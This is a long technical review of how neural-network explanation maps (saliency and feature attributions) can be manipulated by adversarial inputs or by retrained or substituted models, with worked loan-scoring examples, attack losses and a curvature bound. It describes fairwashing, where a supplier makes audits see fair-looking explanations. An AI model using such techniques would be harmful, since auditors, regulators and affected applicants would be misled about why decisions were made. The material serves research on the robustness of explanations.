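# Manipulating and evaluating neural network explanations under adversarial pressure

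## What an explanation map is and who might want to falsify it

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, into a prediction through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network may have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a person cannot learn from reading them why one photograph was labeled "dog" or why a bank turned down one applicant. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to find these reasons. Its most common form of explanation is the feature attribution, a list of scores showing how much each part of the input mattered to a single prediction.

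Developers use these scores to find faults in a model, doctors and security analysts use them when deciding whether to rely on a prediction, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. They all assume that the scores reflect the model. Since 2017, researchers have shown in a growing number of experiments that someone with a motive can often change the scores without changing the predictions.

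### From a prediction to a map of scores

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation map as a function h that takes an input x with d features and returns a vector of d relevance scores, one for each feature. If x is an image, the scores can be displayed as a saliency map, a picture of the same size that is brighter where relevance is higher. The procedure that produces the map is called the explanation method.

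The simplest method takes the gradient of the network's output g:

h(x) = ∂g/∂x

Each entry gives the rate at which the output rises when that feature rises slightly and the others stay where they are. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out a weakness with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU is the function max(0, x), which most image networks apply at every neuron and which has a kink at zero. Here f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input, entry by entry, gives a second common method:

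h(x) = x ⊙ ∂g/∂x

For the flat function it does no better, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of any feature (a black image, for instance), and the method averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

h(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂g(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x dt

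With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance covered is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to g(x) − g(x̄), a property known as completeness.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, starting with a relevance of 1 on the output neuron of the predicted class. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the relevance reaches the input features. LRP and the gradient methods are white-box methods because they need the model's weights.

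LIME and SHAP are black-box methods, which only query the model for predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. It starts with every feature "absent", adds the features one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the prediction. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. In practice SHAP estimates this average, because there are usually too many orders to try them all.

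These methods can disagree even when all of them work as intended. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over orders gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. LIME depends on which altered copies count as "near", SHAP on what "absent" means, and LRP on the rule for passing relevance down. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

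### A loan decision with three features

A linear model makes it possible to see what a score means. Take a lender that computes

score = 2 × income − 1 × loans − 4 × flag

and approves anyone who reaches 2. Income is in tens of thousands of euros, loans is the number of existing loans, and the flag is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with an income of 4, three loans and a flagged postcode gets 8 − 3 − 4 = 1, and the lender refuses. The average applicant has an income of 3, one loan and no flag, and gets 5.

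| Feature | Applicant's value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients (baseline: average applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Loans | 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Postcode flag | 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

All three maps are correct. The gradient column shows how much one more unit of each feature would change the score. The middle column splits the applicant's score of 1 into parts, measured from an imaginary applicant whose features are all zero (Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give the same numbers). The last column splits the gap of −4 between this applicant and the average one. But the columns give a reader different impressions of which feature mattered most. In the middle column, income has by far the largest value and the postcode looks secondary. In the other two, the postcode comes first, and it did decide the case, because without the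 flag the score would have been 5.

### Plausible, faithful and unchanged

People may mean different things when they call an explanation "good". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. They warn against confusing the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will act on it. "Good" can also mean that the explanation stays the same, or nearly so, when the input changes slightly.

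Any of these can hold without the other two, as some variations on the lender show.

- Plausible only. The lender trains a text generator on old refusal letters and highlights whichever field the generator mentions. One applicant reads that income was too low, and a nearly identical applicant reads about existing loans. Both reasons sound sensible, and neither has any connection to the scoring model, which turned on the postcode.
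- Unchanged only. A method returns the map (0, 1, 0) for everybody, meaning that existing loans raised the score and nothing else mattered. It never varies. It is also false, and no loan officer would believe it.
- Faithful only. A badly trained network has learned to score applicants by the larger of two numbers, the hour at which the application arrived and the number of letters in the surname. For a nine-letter surname at 9.01 hours the gradient is (1, 0). About a minute earlier, at 8.99 hours, it is (0, 1). The output has moved by 0.01 and all the relevance has jumped to the other feature. The map looks absurd and changes abruptly, but it describes this model correctly.

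Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put numbers on two of these properties. Their max-sensitivity is the largest distance between the map at x and the map at any input within a small radius of x. Their infidelity measures how well the map predicts the effect of larger changes. For a random change I to the input, it is the average of

(I · h(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

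that is, the squared gap between the change the map implies and the change that occurs. The constant map (0, 1, 0) has a max-sensitivity of zero, which is the best possible value. Removing the postcode flag exposes it: the map implies no change, the score moves by 4, and the squared error is 16. The gradient of the linear model has an infidelity of zero for every change.

Researchers disagree about whether a faithful map should also stay unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg list a working definition from the literature under which a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This definition assumes that a model uses similar reasoning for similar inputs. The surname network does not, so a map that stayed constant there would be wrong. A sudden change in a map may therefore come from the method or the model, and the change alone does not show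 which.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the features with high scores and checking how the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and treats validation as an open problem. This helps an attacker, because the victim has no agreed reference map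 for comparison.

### Who would want a false map

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts the attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the explanation itself. In practice, what an attacker changes depends on their position.

A user who submits inputs can alter only those inputs. An input manipulation leaves the prediction unchanged, so a refused applicant stays refused, but it can mislead whoever reads the map. An applicant whose approval rests on an inflated income figure might adjust other fields so that the loan officer checks those instead, although a form with few fields leaves little room for this. A program file leaves much more room. An attacker could alter a malicious file so that the detector still raises an alarm but the map highlights harmless code, and a busy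 analyst may then dismiss the alarm as false. The most direct way to find such alterations is to differentiate through the model, which requires access to it, but Baniecki and Biecek also list attacks that need only queries.

A supplier who trains the model has more options. A lender, or the firm that sells it software, can take a model that relies on the postcode and retrain it so that its explanation maps show income while its decisions barely change. An auditor who runs an unaltered explanation method on that model gets a misleading result, which is one form of what researchers call fairwashing. The supplier of a malware detector that relies on a crude shortcut such as file size might want its maps to highlight suspicious code instead, to make the product look better to buyers. A malicious supplier could also plant a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes the model behave differently whenever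 a file contains it. Outsiders who slip records into the training data can gain some of the same control.

A supplier who also computes the explanation can falsify it without altering the model. When an applicant asks why the lender refused, the lender can answer with a map computed from a different, fair-looking model. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Merrer and Trédan in which users needed an impractically large number of queries to detect this substitution. In a milder version with no false numbers, the lender could publish only the gradient × input column from the example above, where income dominates, and withhold the other two. Baniecki and Biecek call it "XAI-washing" when companies claim to provide explanations to meet legal requirements but the explanations are not authentic.

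Some evidence suggests that manipulated explanations deceive readers. In one study in the survey, 140 crowd workers gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. Another study, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, used a model for bail decisions. Trust fell when the explanation included race or gender and rose when it included features that experts consider relevant, which gives a supplier a reason to hide race and gender. The evidence is uneven across the two cases used here, however. At least five of the attacks in the survey's table use credit data, while only one, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, uses PDF and Android files.

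### Measuring whether two maps are alike

To claim that an attack worked, researchers need to show that the new map is close to the attacker's target map. For images, they also need to show that the altered picture is close to the original. Dombrowski and colleagues use three measures for both comparisons.

- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. Higher means more similar, and 1 means identical.
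- The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) measures whether the scores in two maps rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more similar.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between matching scores. Lower means more similar, and 0 means identical.

The PCC ignores scale, so a map and a copy with every score doubled have a PCC of 1, whereas the MSE depends heavily on scale. Dombrowski and colleagues rescale each map so that its scores add up to one. The average score in a 224 by 224 pixel map is then about 0.00002, so even unrelated maps can have a tiny MSE. An MSE value is therefore hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

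Two explanation maps can also have a high similarity score and still differ in an important way. The last two columns of the loan table, (8, −3, −4) and (2, −2, −4), have a PCC of 0.97, but income has the largest score in magnitude in the first and the postcode does in the second.

### The early tests

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made imperceptible changes to images that kept the predicted label the same but produced very different maps. Baniecki and Biecek credit them with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. Two other papers from the same period addressed the more basic question of whether the maps reflect the model at all, without assuming a particular attacker.

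In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two networks that differ only in a constant shift of the input and a change in the first layer's biases that cancels it. A neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. They added the same vector m to every input and replaced b with b − wᵀm. The neuron then computes wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm, which equals wᵀx + b, so the later layers are also unaffected. They tested this on handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%.

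The plain gradient gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero did not. Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline also did, because the darkest pixel value shifts along with the data, but it failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern instead of a uniform shift. They then chose the shift m so that the map for a digit would show a hand-drawn cat, and the cat appeared in the maps of several methods. A person looking at the picture would notice the cat, so they were more worried about sound and text, where nobody can check by eye.

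The loan model behaves the same way. If the lender records each feature as a difference from the average applicant and adds a constant of 5 to the model's score, every decision stays the same, but gradient × input changes from (8, −3, −4) to (2, −2, −4). Arguably neither map is wrong, since the method measures from zero and the lender has moved the zero. But a person reading the map has to know where zero is, and the lender chooses it.

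*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanation maps depend on what a model has learned. It replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down. A map that depends on the learned weights should change as they are replaced. The gradient map changed, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that works from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

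The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several steps, and the SSIM stayed high. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape stays visible in the map whatever the model does.

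In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on new data. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Researchers still run these checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to models that locate objects in images, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the weight test on the maps of a new image classifier. A method that fails the weight test cannot help anyone debug or audit the model, because its maps don't depend on the weights. But passing doesn't show that a method resists manipulation. The plain gradient passed both of Adebayo's tests and the constant shift, yet it is one of the six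 methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated to produce maps of their choosing by altering the input.

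## Changing the explanation by changing the input

Dombrowski and colleagues aimed to make the explanation match a false map they had chosen in advance. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that the network still recognised a dog, but the explanation map matched the one for a photograph of a cat. They set three conditions for the altered image x_adv = x + δx. In these conditions, g is the network, h is the explanation method and hᵗ is the target map.

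1. The network's output stays nearly the same: g(x_adv) ≈ g(x).
2. The explanation is close to the target map: h(x_adv) ≈ hᵗ.
3. The change δx is so small that a person hardly notices it.

The attack must keep the probabilities of all classes roughly unchanged, not just the predicted label. If the network assigned "dog" a probability of 90% before the attack, it should assign about 90% afterwards, so checking the model's confidence would not reveal the change.

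### How the search works

The attack turns the conditions into a single number, the loss, and looks for an image that makes it small:

L = ‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the current map and the target. The second, weighted by γ, is the squared distance between the current output and the original output.

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute its map, its output and the loss.
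3. Work out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat, 500 times for Integrated Gradients and 1,500 times for the other methods.

The printed loss has no term for the size of δx, but the paper's supplement lists a weight for the error of "the images". This could be the weight on such a term or on the output term.

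Step 3 fails on an ordinary ReLU network. Improving the map requires calculating how it changes when a pixel changes. With the gradient method the map is already a derivative of the output, so the search needs the second derivative, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink. The network that scores loan applicants by the larger of arrival hour and surname length has the same problem. For a nine-letter surname at 8.90 hours, the map is (0, 1), with all the relevance on the surname. An attacker who wants (1, 0) can try 8.92 or 8.95 but will still get exactly (0, 1), and so can't tell from the map that a later hour is better.

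Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU during the search with softplus:

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus bends gradually where ReLU has its kink, and a larger β makes the bend sharper. In the surname network with β = 10, the map at 8.90 hours is (0.27, 0.73), and the score for the hour rises steadily as the arrival gets later, which gives the search a direction to follow. At 9.01 hours, the real network's map matches the attacker's target, (1, 0), and the network's output has barely changed.

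At that point, however, the softplus version gives (0.52, 0.48) with β = 10 and (0.73, 0.27) even with β = 100, so the substitute network's map can be quite different from the real one. The victim will run the ReLU network, so Dombrowski and colleagues tested the finished images on that network. For most methods, they also raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which improved the results slightly but was not essential. For DenseNet-121, they had to raise it from 30 to 300 because the softplus maps did not resemble the ReLU maps at lower values.

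### The 2019 experiments

The main experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. For each explanation method, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen images, taking each target map from another random image. The six methods were the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which works like the gradient but first multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from training data.

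The network classified every altered image the same way as the original. The median distance between the old and new outputs was on the order of 0.001 for all six methods, so a probability of 90% would typically change by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

The evidence on similarity is harder to compare with other work. Dombrowski and colleagues plotted the SSIM, PCC and MSE between the target map and the resulting map, and between the original and altered images. They concluded that both pairs were very similar on all three measures, and checked this by eye. But they published the values only as box plots and set no threshold for a successful attack, so they reported no success rate. They put the images from all the runs online for readers to judge.

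They then tested fewer methods on other networks and data. Results for the gradient method were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they attacked LRP on a VGG-16 network with about 92% accuracy and showed two examples.

### Three related attacks

An ordinary adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, without trying to control the explanation. A standard way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps towards the wrong class and, after each step, brings every pixel back to within a fixed distance ε of its original value.

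Ghorbani and colleagues kept the predicted label and attacked the map. They compared three versions of the attack, each with a different aim:

- to lower the relevance of the pixels that originally had the most,
- to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible,
- to concentrate relevance in a region that the attacker picks.

They ran the first two attacks on 512 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and compared them with random noise of the same size. With the noise alone, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three main methods to attack. They also attacked a different kind of explanation, which names the training images that most influenced a prediction. On average, only two of the top five training images stayed in the top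 five.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this earlier work as untargeted, meaning that it changes the map without aiming for a particular result. That is true of the first two versions, but in the third, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. They had also already used the softplus substitution. A reviewer of the 2019 NeurIPS conference paper by Dombrowski and colleagues objected that the targeted attack was not new. The objection is fair with regard to the idea, but the 2019 paper added finer control, since its target gives a value for every pixel and its loss holds the whole output steady. It also tested targeted attacks systematically, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues gave only examples of the version aimed at a region.

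The third attack changes the prediction as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, started from the idea that explanations can expose ordinary adversarial examples, because an input that fools the classifier often has a visibly odd map. Their attack, ADV², removes this warning sign. Written in the same notation as before, it minimises

−log g_c(x_adv) + λ ‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖²

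while no pixel moves by more than ε. Here g_c is the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the map counts. The map term is the same as in the 2019 loss, but the other term now pushes the output towards a new class instead of holding it in place. If the attacker uses the original image's own map as the target, the model gives a wrong answer with a normal-looking explanation.

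Zhang and colleagues applied this attack to four kinds of explanation method, using standard image collections and a skin cancer diagnosis task. Some methods needed extra work, including MASK, which finds its map by searching for the parts of the image whose replacement with noise most reduces the prediction. The attacker cannot directly differentiate through this search, so the attack alternates between updating the image and updating the mask.

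| Attack | Prediction | Explanation map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | Changes to a wrong class | Not considered |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Label stays the same | Moves away from the original, or towards a chosen region |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | All class probabilities stay nearly the same | Matches a chosen map |
| Zhang and colleagues | Changes to a chosen class | Matches a chosen map, which can be the original one |

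A manipulated map, like the map of the surname network, can still describe the model correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. But the map misleads a reader who takes it as the reason the model classifies this picture as a dog, because such a reason should not depend on changes that nobody can see.

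### How arbitrary is "arbitrary"?

Dombrowski and colleagues claim that explanations can be manipulated arbitrarily. Their experiments support something narrower.

Nearly all the targets were maps that the same explanation method had produced for other photographs. The one exception in the paper, a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", shows that a target does not have to look like a natural map, but it is a single example. The maps also sum absolute values over the colour channels, so they record how much each pixel mattered but not whether it counted for or against the prediction. Finding out whether an attacker could make evidence against a class appear as evidence for it would require a different test.

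All six methods are white-box, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not attack LIME or SHAP. Each attack also targeted only one method, while a careful reader might compute maps with several methods. Zhang and colleagues found that an input made to fool one type of explanation method often fails to fool another.

The size of the input change is the least certain part of the result. Dombrowski and colleagues did not measure how close to the target explanation they could get under a fixed limit on the change, or repeat the attack with smaller and smaller limits. They used similarity scores and their own inspection to judge whether the change was visible, and did not test it on other viewers. Their curvature theorem does not fill this gap, because it bounds how far a gradient map can move but does not prove that an attacker can reach every map within that bound.

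The attacker also had complete access to the network and could slightly change every one of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Ghorbani and colleagues found the smaller CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet images, which fits their view that more input features make a map more fragile. Results on photographs do not show that the same attack works on loan forms or program code, because a loan form has only a few fields and code cannot change by a fraction of an instruction.

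### Whether a person would believe the map

Producing a cat-shaped explanation map for a dog photograph shows that an attacker can control the explanation, but the map would puzzle anyone who looked at it. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) asked what an attack has to achieve when a person sees the input, the predicted class and the explanation together. Their framework is conceptual, with no experiments, but it helps to separate attacks that could work in practice from those a person would notice.

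In the first case the class is right and the explanation is wrong, as in the attacks on the map alone. A lender's model might correctly reject an applicant but give the wrong reason, so the applicant tries to fix something that didn't matter. The false explanation could also make a fair model look biased, which is the reverse of fairwashing. In another case the class is wrong and the explanation supports it, which may make the reader more confident in the error. The explanation can also fit the true class while the prediction is wrong. The explanation and prediction then conflict, so the attacker's best option is an ambiguous explanation that fits both classes.

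Which attacks can succeed depends on how much the reader knows about the task. According to Vadillo and colleagues, almost any attack can succeed against someone with no knowledge of it. A reader with moderate knowledge may be unable to diagnose a skin image but can see where the dark spots are, so the map has to highlight something sensible. An expert will notice a plainly wrong class or explanation, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguity. If a photograph contains two objects, for example, the attacker can make the model name the less important one and highlight it. In some settings, such as self-driving cars, the explanation hardly matters because nobody has time to read it. In others, such as predicting machine failures, it matters more than the prediction because an engineer needs to know why the machine will fail.

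In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues chose their target maps at random rather than for plausibility, and they did not show the manipulated maps to people who had to make decisions with them. A doctor would be more likely to accept a map whose highlighted area had moved from one suspicious spot to another. Such a target is probably also easier to reach, because it has more in common with the original map.

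### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies extend the attack to newer models, to audio, and to settings where the attacker cannot see inside the model. They confirm that an explanation map can change considerably while the prediction stays the same. But none of them reproduces a complete target map, so the evidence for the strongest part of the 2019 claim still comes mainly from the 2019 experiments.

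*Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) aimed a black-box attack at the kind of system that Zhang's group had attacked. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a single-step black-box attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. For a picture of a dog, the attacker finds the class that the model considers second most likely, say "cat", and picks the image that the model most confidently labels as a cat. The attacker then computes the explanation map for the cat image, selects a share of its most relevant features, and blends them faintly into the dog picture at the same positions. A weight α sets the strength of the blend, so α = 0.03 means 3% cat and 97% dog at those positions.

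They tested this on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, with three explanation methods. As a baseline they added random noise. They measured the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total of the original map. The results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by passing relevance back through the network, include these:

| Model | α | Share of features blended in | Change in map, attack | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, attack |
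|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 5% | 61.1% | 63.1% | 4.74 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 80% | 110.6% | 96.4% | 16.76 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 5% | 54.2% | 23.2% | 0.77 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 5% | 133.1% | 80.6% | 4.46 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 80% | 188.8% | 122.0% | 12.97 |

On the transformer, the attack clearly changes the explanation more than noise does. On ResNet-18, when the attacker blends in 5% of the features or less, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP map more than the attack did at every strength tested. The strongest settings change the map most, but they also move the model's confidence by more than ten percentage points, which no longer meets the 2019 condition of a nearly constant output. Because there is no target map, the attacker can disturb the explanation but has little control over what it shows instead. The attacker must also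 be able to request explanations for images of their own choosing, which is not a trivial level of access.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The explanation is a heatmap showing how closely each patch of the image matches the text. The attack, X-Shift, alters the image so that its patches match a different text more closely, while preserving the match for the whole image. In one example, CLIP still labels a picture "bench", but the heatmap highlights the background instead of the bench.

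Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box and say it needs no access to the model's parameters. But every step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which an attacker would normally compute by running a copy of the model. That is easy for CLIP, whose weights are public, but much harder for a private model.

The paper measured success by comparing the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack. The overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 means no change. Across three versions of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, and on two other image collections it was 0.56 to 0.61 (MS-COCO) and 0.73 to 0.87 (Flickr30k). These figures make the change look larger than it is, because two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 still share two thirds of their patches. On Flickr30k, about 84% to 93% of the top patches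 stayed the same. This partial shift does not support the paper's conclusion that CLIP explanations can be manipulated arbitrarily.

Two other results weaken the study. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the loss that targets the explanation, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, which means the heatmap changed more without it, although their text describes the opposite. They also cite small changes in probability, at most 0.004 in the main experiment, as evidence that predictions were stable. This evidence is weak because, in their own comparison, ordinary adversarial attacks changed the predicted label while moving no probability by more than 0.0061. The better evidence is that X-Shift kept the label in both examples in that comparison, with a limit on pixel changes 32 times smaller than that of the ordinary attacks.

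Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, studied the problem in detectors of AI-generated music. Changes to audio need to be inaudible rather than invisible, and the size of a change in the waveform does not reliably predict what people hear. Their attack therefore uses masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds near it in pitch. It computes from the original recording how much added sound the music would mask, and penalises anything above that level. The rest of the loss pushes the new explanation map away from the original and keeps the prediction the same.

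Kitłowski and colleagues tested 100 recordings on three detectors, using Grad-CAM and LRP for the explanations. On PESQ, an automatic measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the masking attack had median scores between 3.77 and 4.43, while an ordinary PGD attack on the maps stayed below 2.9. Dense rock and electronic music left the attack more room to alter the signal than classical and acoustic recordings with many silences. They measured sound quality only with software and did not run listening tests.

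To compare the detectors, the paper ranks results by a score that combines the change in the map with sound quality and is zero if the prediction changed. AST was the easiest detector to manipulate, with a mean rank of 3.0, and SpecTTTra was the hardest, at 7.8. These ranks show which model was more fragile but not how far its maps moved. The paper also concludes that models based on attention, the mechanism behind transformers, are easier to manipulate than convolutional ones. Its ranking gives mixed support for this, because AST and SpecTTTra both use attention and the convolutional model, VGGish, ranked between them.

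## Why a small change to the input can redirect the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues explained geometrically why their attack works. On a hiking map, a contour line joins places of equal height, and the steepest way uphill is always at a right angle to the line. In a neural network, the output for the predicted class corresponds to height, and all the inputs that share one output value form a surface, S. With two input features, S is a curve, like a contour line. For a 224 by 224 colour image, S has 150,527 dimensions, one fewer than the number of values in the image.

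The gradient is perpendicular to S at every point. Moving along S in a direction v leaves the output unchanged, so the rate of change ∇g · v is zero. An attacker who wants to keep the output and change the gradient map therefore has to move along S to a point where S has a different orientation. A linear model has no such point because its gradient is constant. The lender's gradient, for example, is (2, −1, −4) for every applicant. If S bends sharply, a point with a different gradient direction may be very close to the original input.

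### How far the gradient can turn

How far the gradient turns depends on how sharply the surface bends and how far the attacker travels along it.

Principal curvatures measure how a surface bends. When an ant walks along a pipe of radius r, the direction perpendicular to the surface stays the same. When it walks around the pipe, that direction turns at a rate of 1/r, which is faster on a thin pipe than on a thick one. These two rates, 0 and 1/r, are the pipe's principal curvatures. A surface with more dimensions has one principal curvature for each dimension, and the perpendicular direction never turns faster than λ_max, the largest of their absolute values.

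Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest route between two points that stays on the surface, like the distance between two cities over the globe instead of through a tunnel.

The 2019 theorem combines the two. It applies to a network with softplus activations and makes two assumptions about the inputs on S within some radius of a point p. They must form one connected piece, and the gradient must have a length of at least c > 0 everywhere on that piece. Let h(x) be the gradient rescaled to length 1, which doesn't change the relative importance of the features. Then for any other point p₀ on the piece,

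‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here d is the geodesic distance, β is the sharpness of the softplus, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights and c. The proof has four steps.

1. It bounds the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of g, which shows how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each feature changes. The slope of a softplus never exceeds 1, and the slope changes at a rate of at most β/4. The Hessian therefore can't exceed β times a constant built from the weights.
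2. It shows that the curvature of S is the Hessian, restricted to directions along S, divided by the length of the gradient. The same push turns a short gradient further than a long one.
3. Since the gradient is never shorter than c, no principal curvature can exceed βC.
4. It adds up the turning along the shortest route from p to p₀.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network shows the effect:

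g(x₁, x₂) = softplus(x₁) + softplus(x₂)

The function's gradient has the entries 1/(1 + e^(−βx₁)) and 1/(1 + e^(−βx₂)). Take the points A = (0.05, −0.05) and B = (−0.05, 0.05). The outputs at A and B are equal because swapping the two features doesn't change the sum. The straight-line distance between the points is about 0.14.

| | β = 100 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at A | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.512, 0.488) |
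| Gradient at B | (0.007, 0.993) | (0.488, 0.512) |
| Angle between the two | 89° | 3° |
| Largest curvature on the way | 19.5 | 0.35 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.164 | 0.141 |
| Limit from the theorem (curvature × distance) | 3.2 | 0.050 |
| Actual change in the rescaled gradient | 1.40 | 0.050 |

With β = 100, the curve of equal output runs almost straight up from A and turns by about 45° near (0.05, 0). It then follows a diagonal, turns by another 45° near (0, 0.05) and runs almost level to B. Nearly all the relevance shifts from x₁ to x₂ between A and B. With β = 1, the curve between the points is almost straight and the two scores hardly change.

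The theorem's bound is very tight for β = 1, where the curve bends slowly and evenly. For β = 100, the bound is at least 2, which gives no information because two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart.

### A bound that lets the output move

The theorem requires exactly equal outputs. The attack only keeps the output approximately constant, so the altered image usually lies slightly off the surface. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, closed this gap with a shorter argument. Take any path γ from x to x_adv, and let h now be the ordinary gradient, without rescaling. Each entry of h changes by the sum of its small changes along the path:

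h_j(x_adv) − h_j(x) = ∫_γ Σᵢ (∂²g / ∂xᵢ∂x_j) dxᵢ

Suppose that the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is nowhere larger than H*. A short step can then change the gradient by at most H* times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives

‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖ ≤ H* · L(γ)

where L(γ) is the length of the path. Nothing in this derivation needs the output to stay constant, so the path may leave the surface. It may even be a straight line, in which case L(γ) is simply the size of the change to the input.

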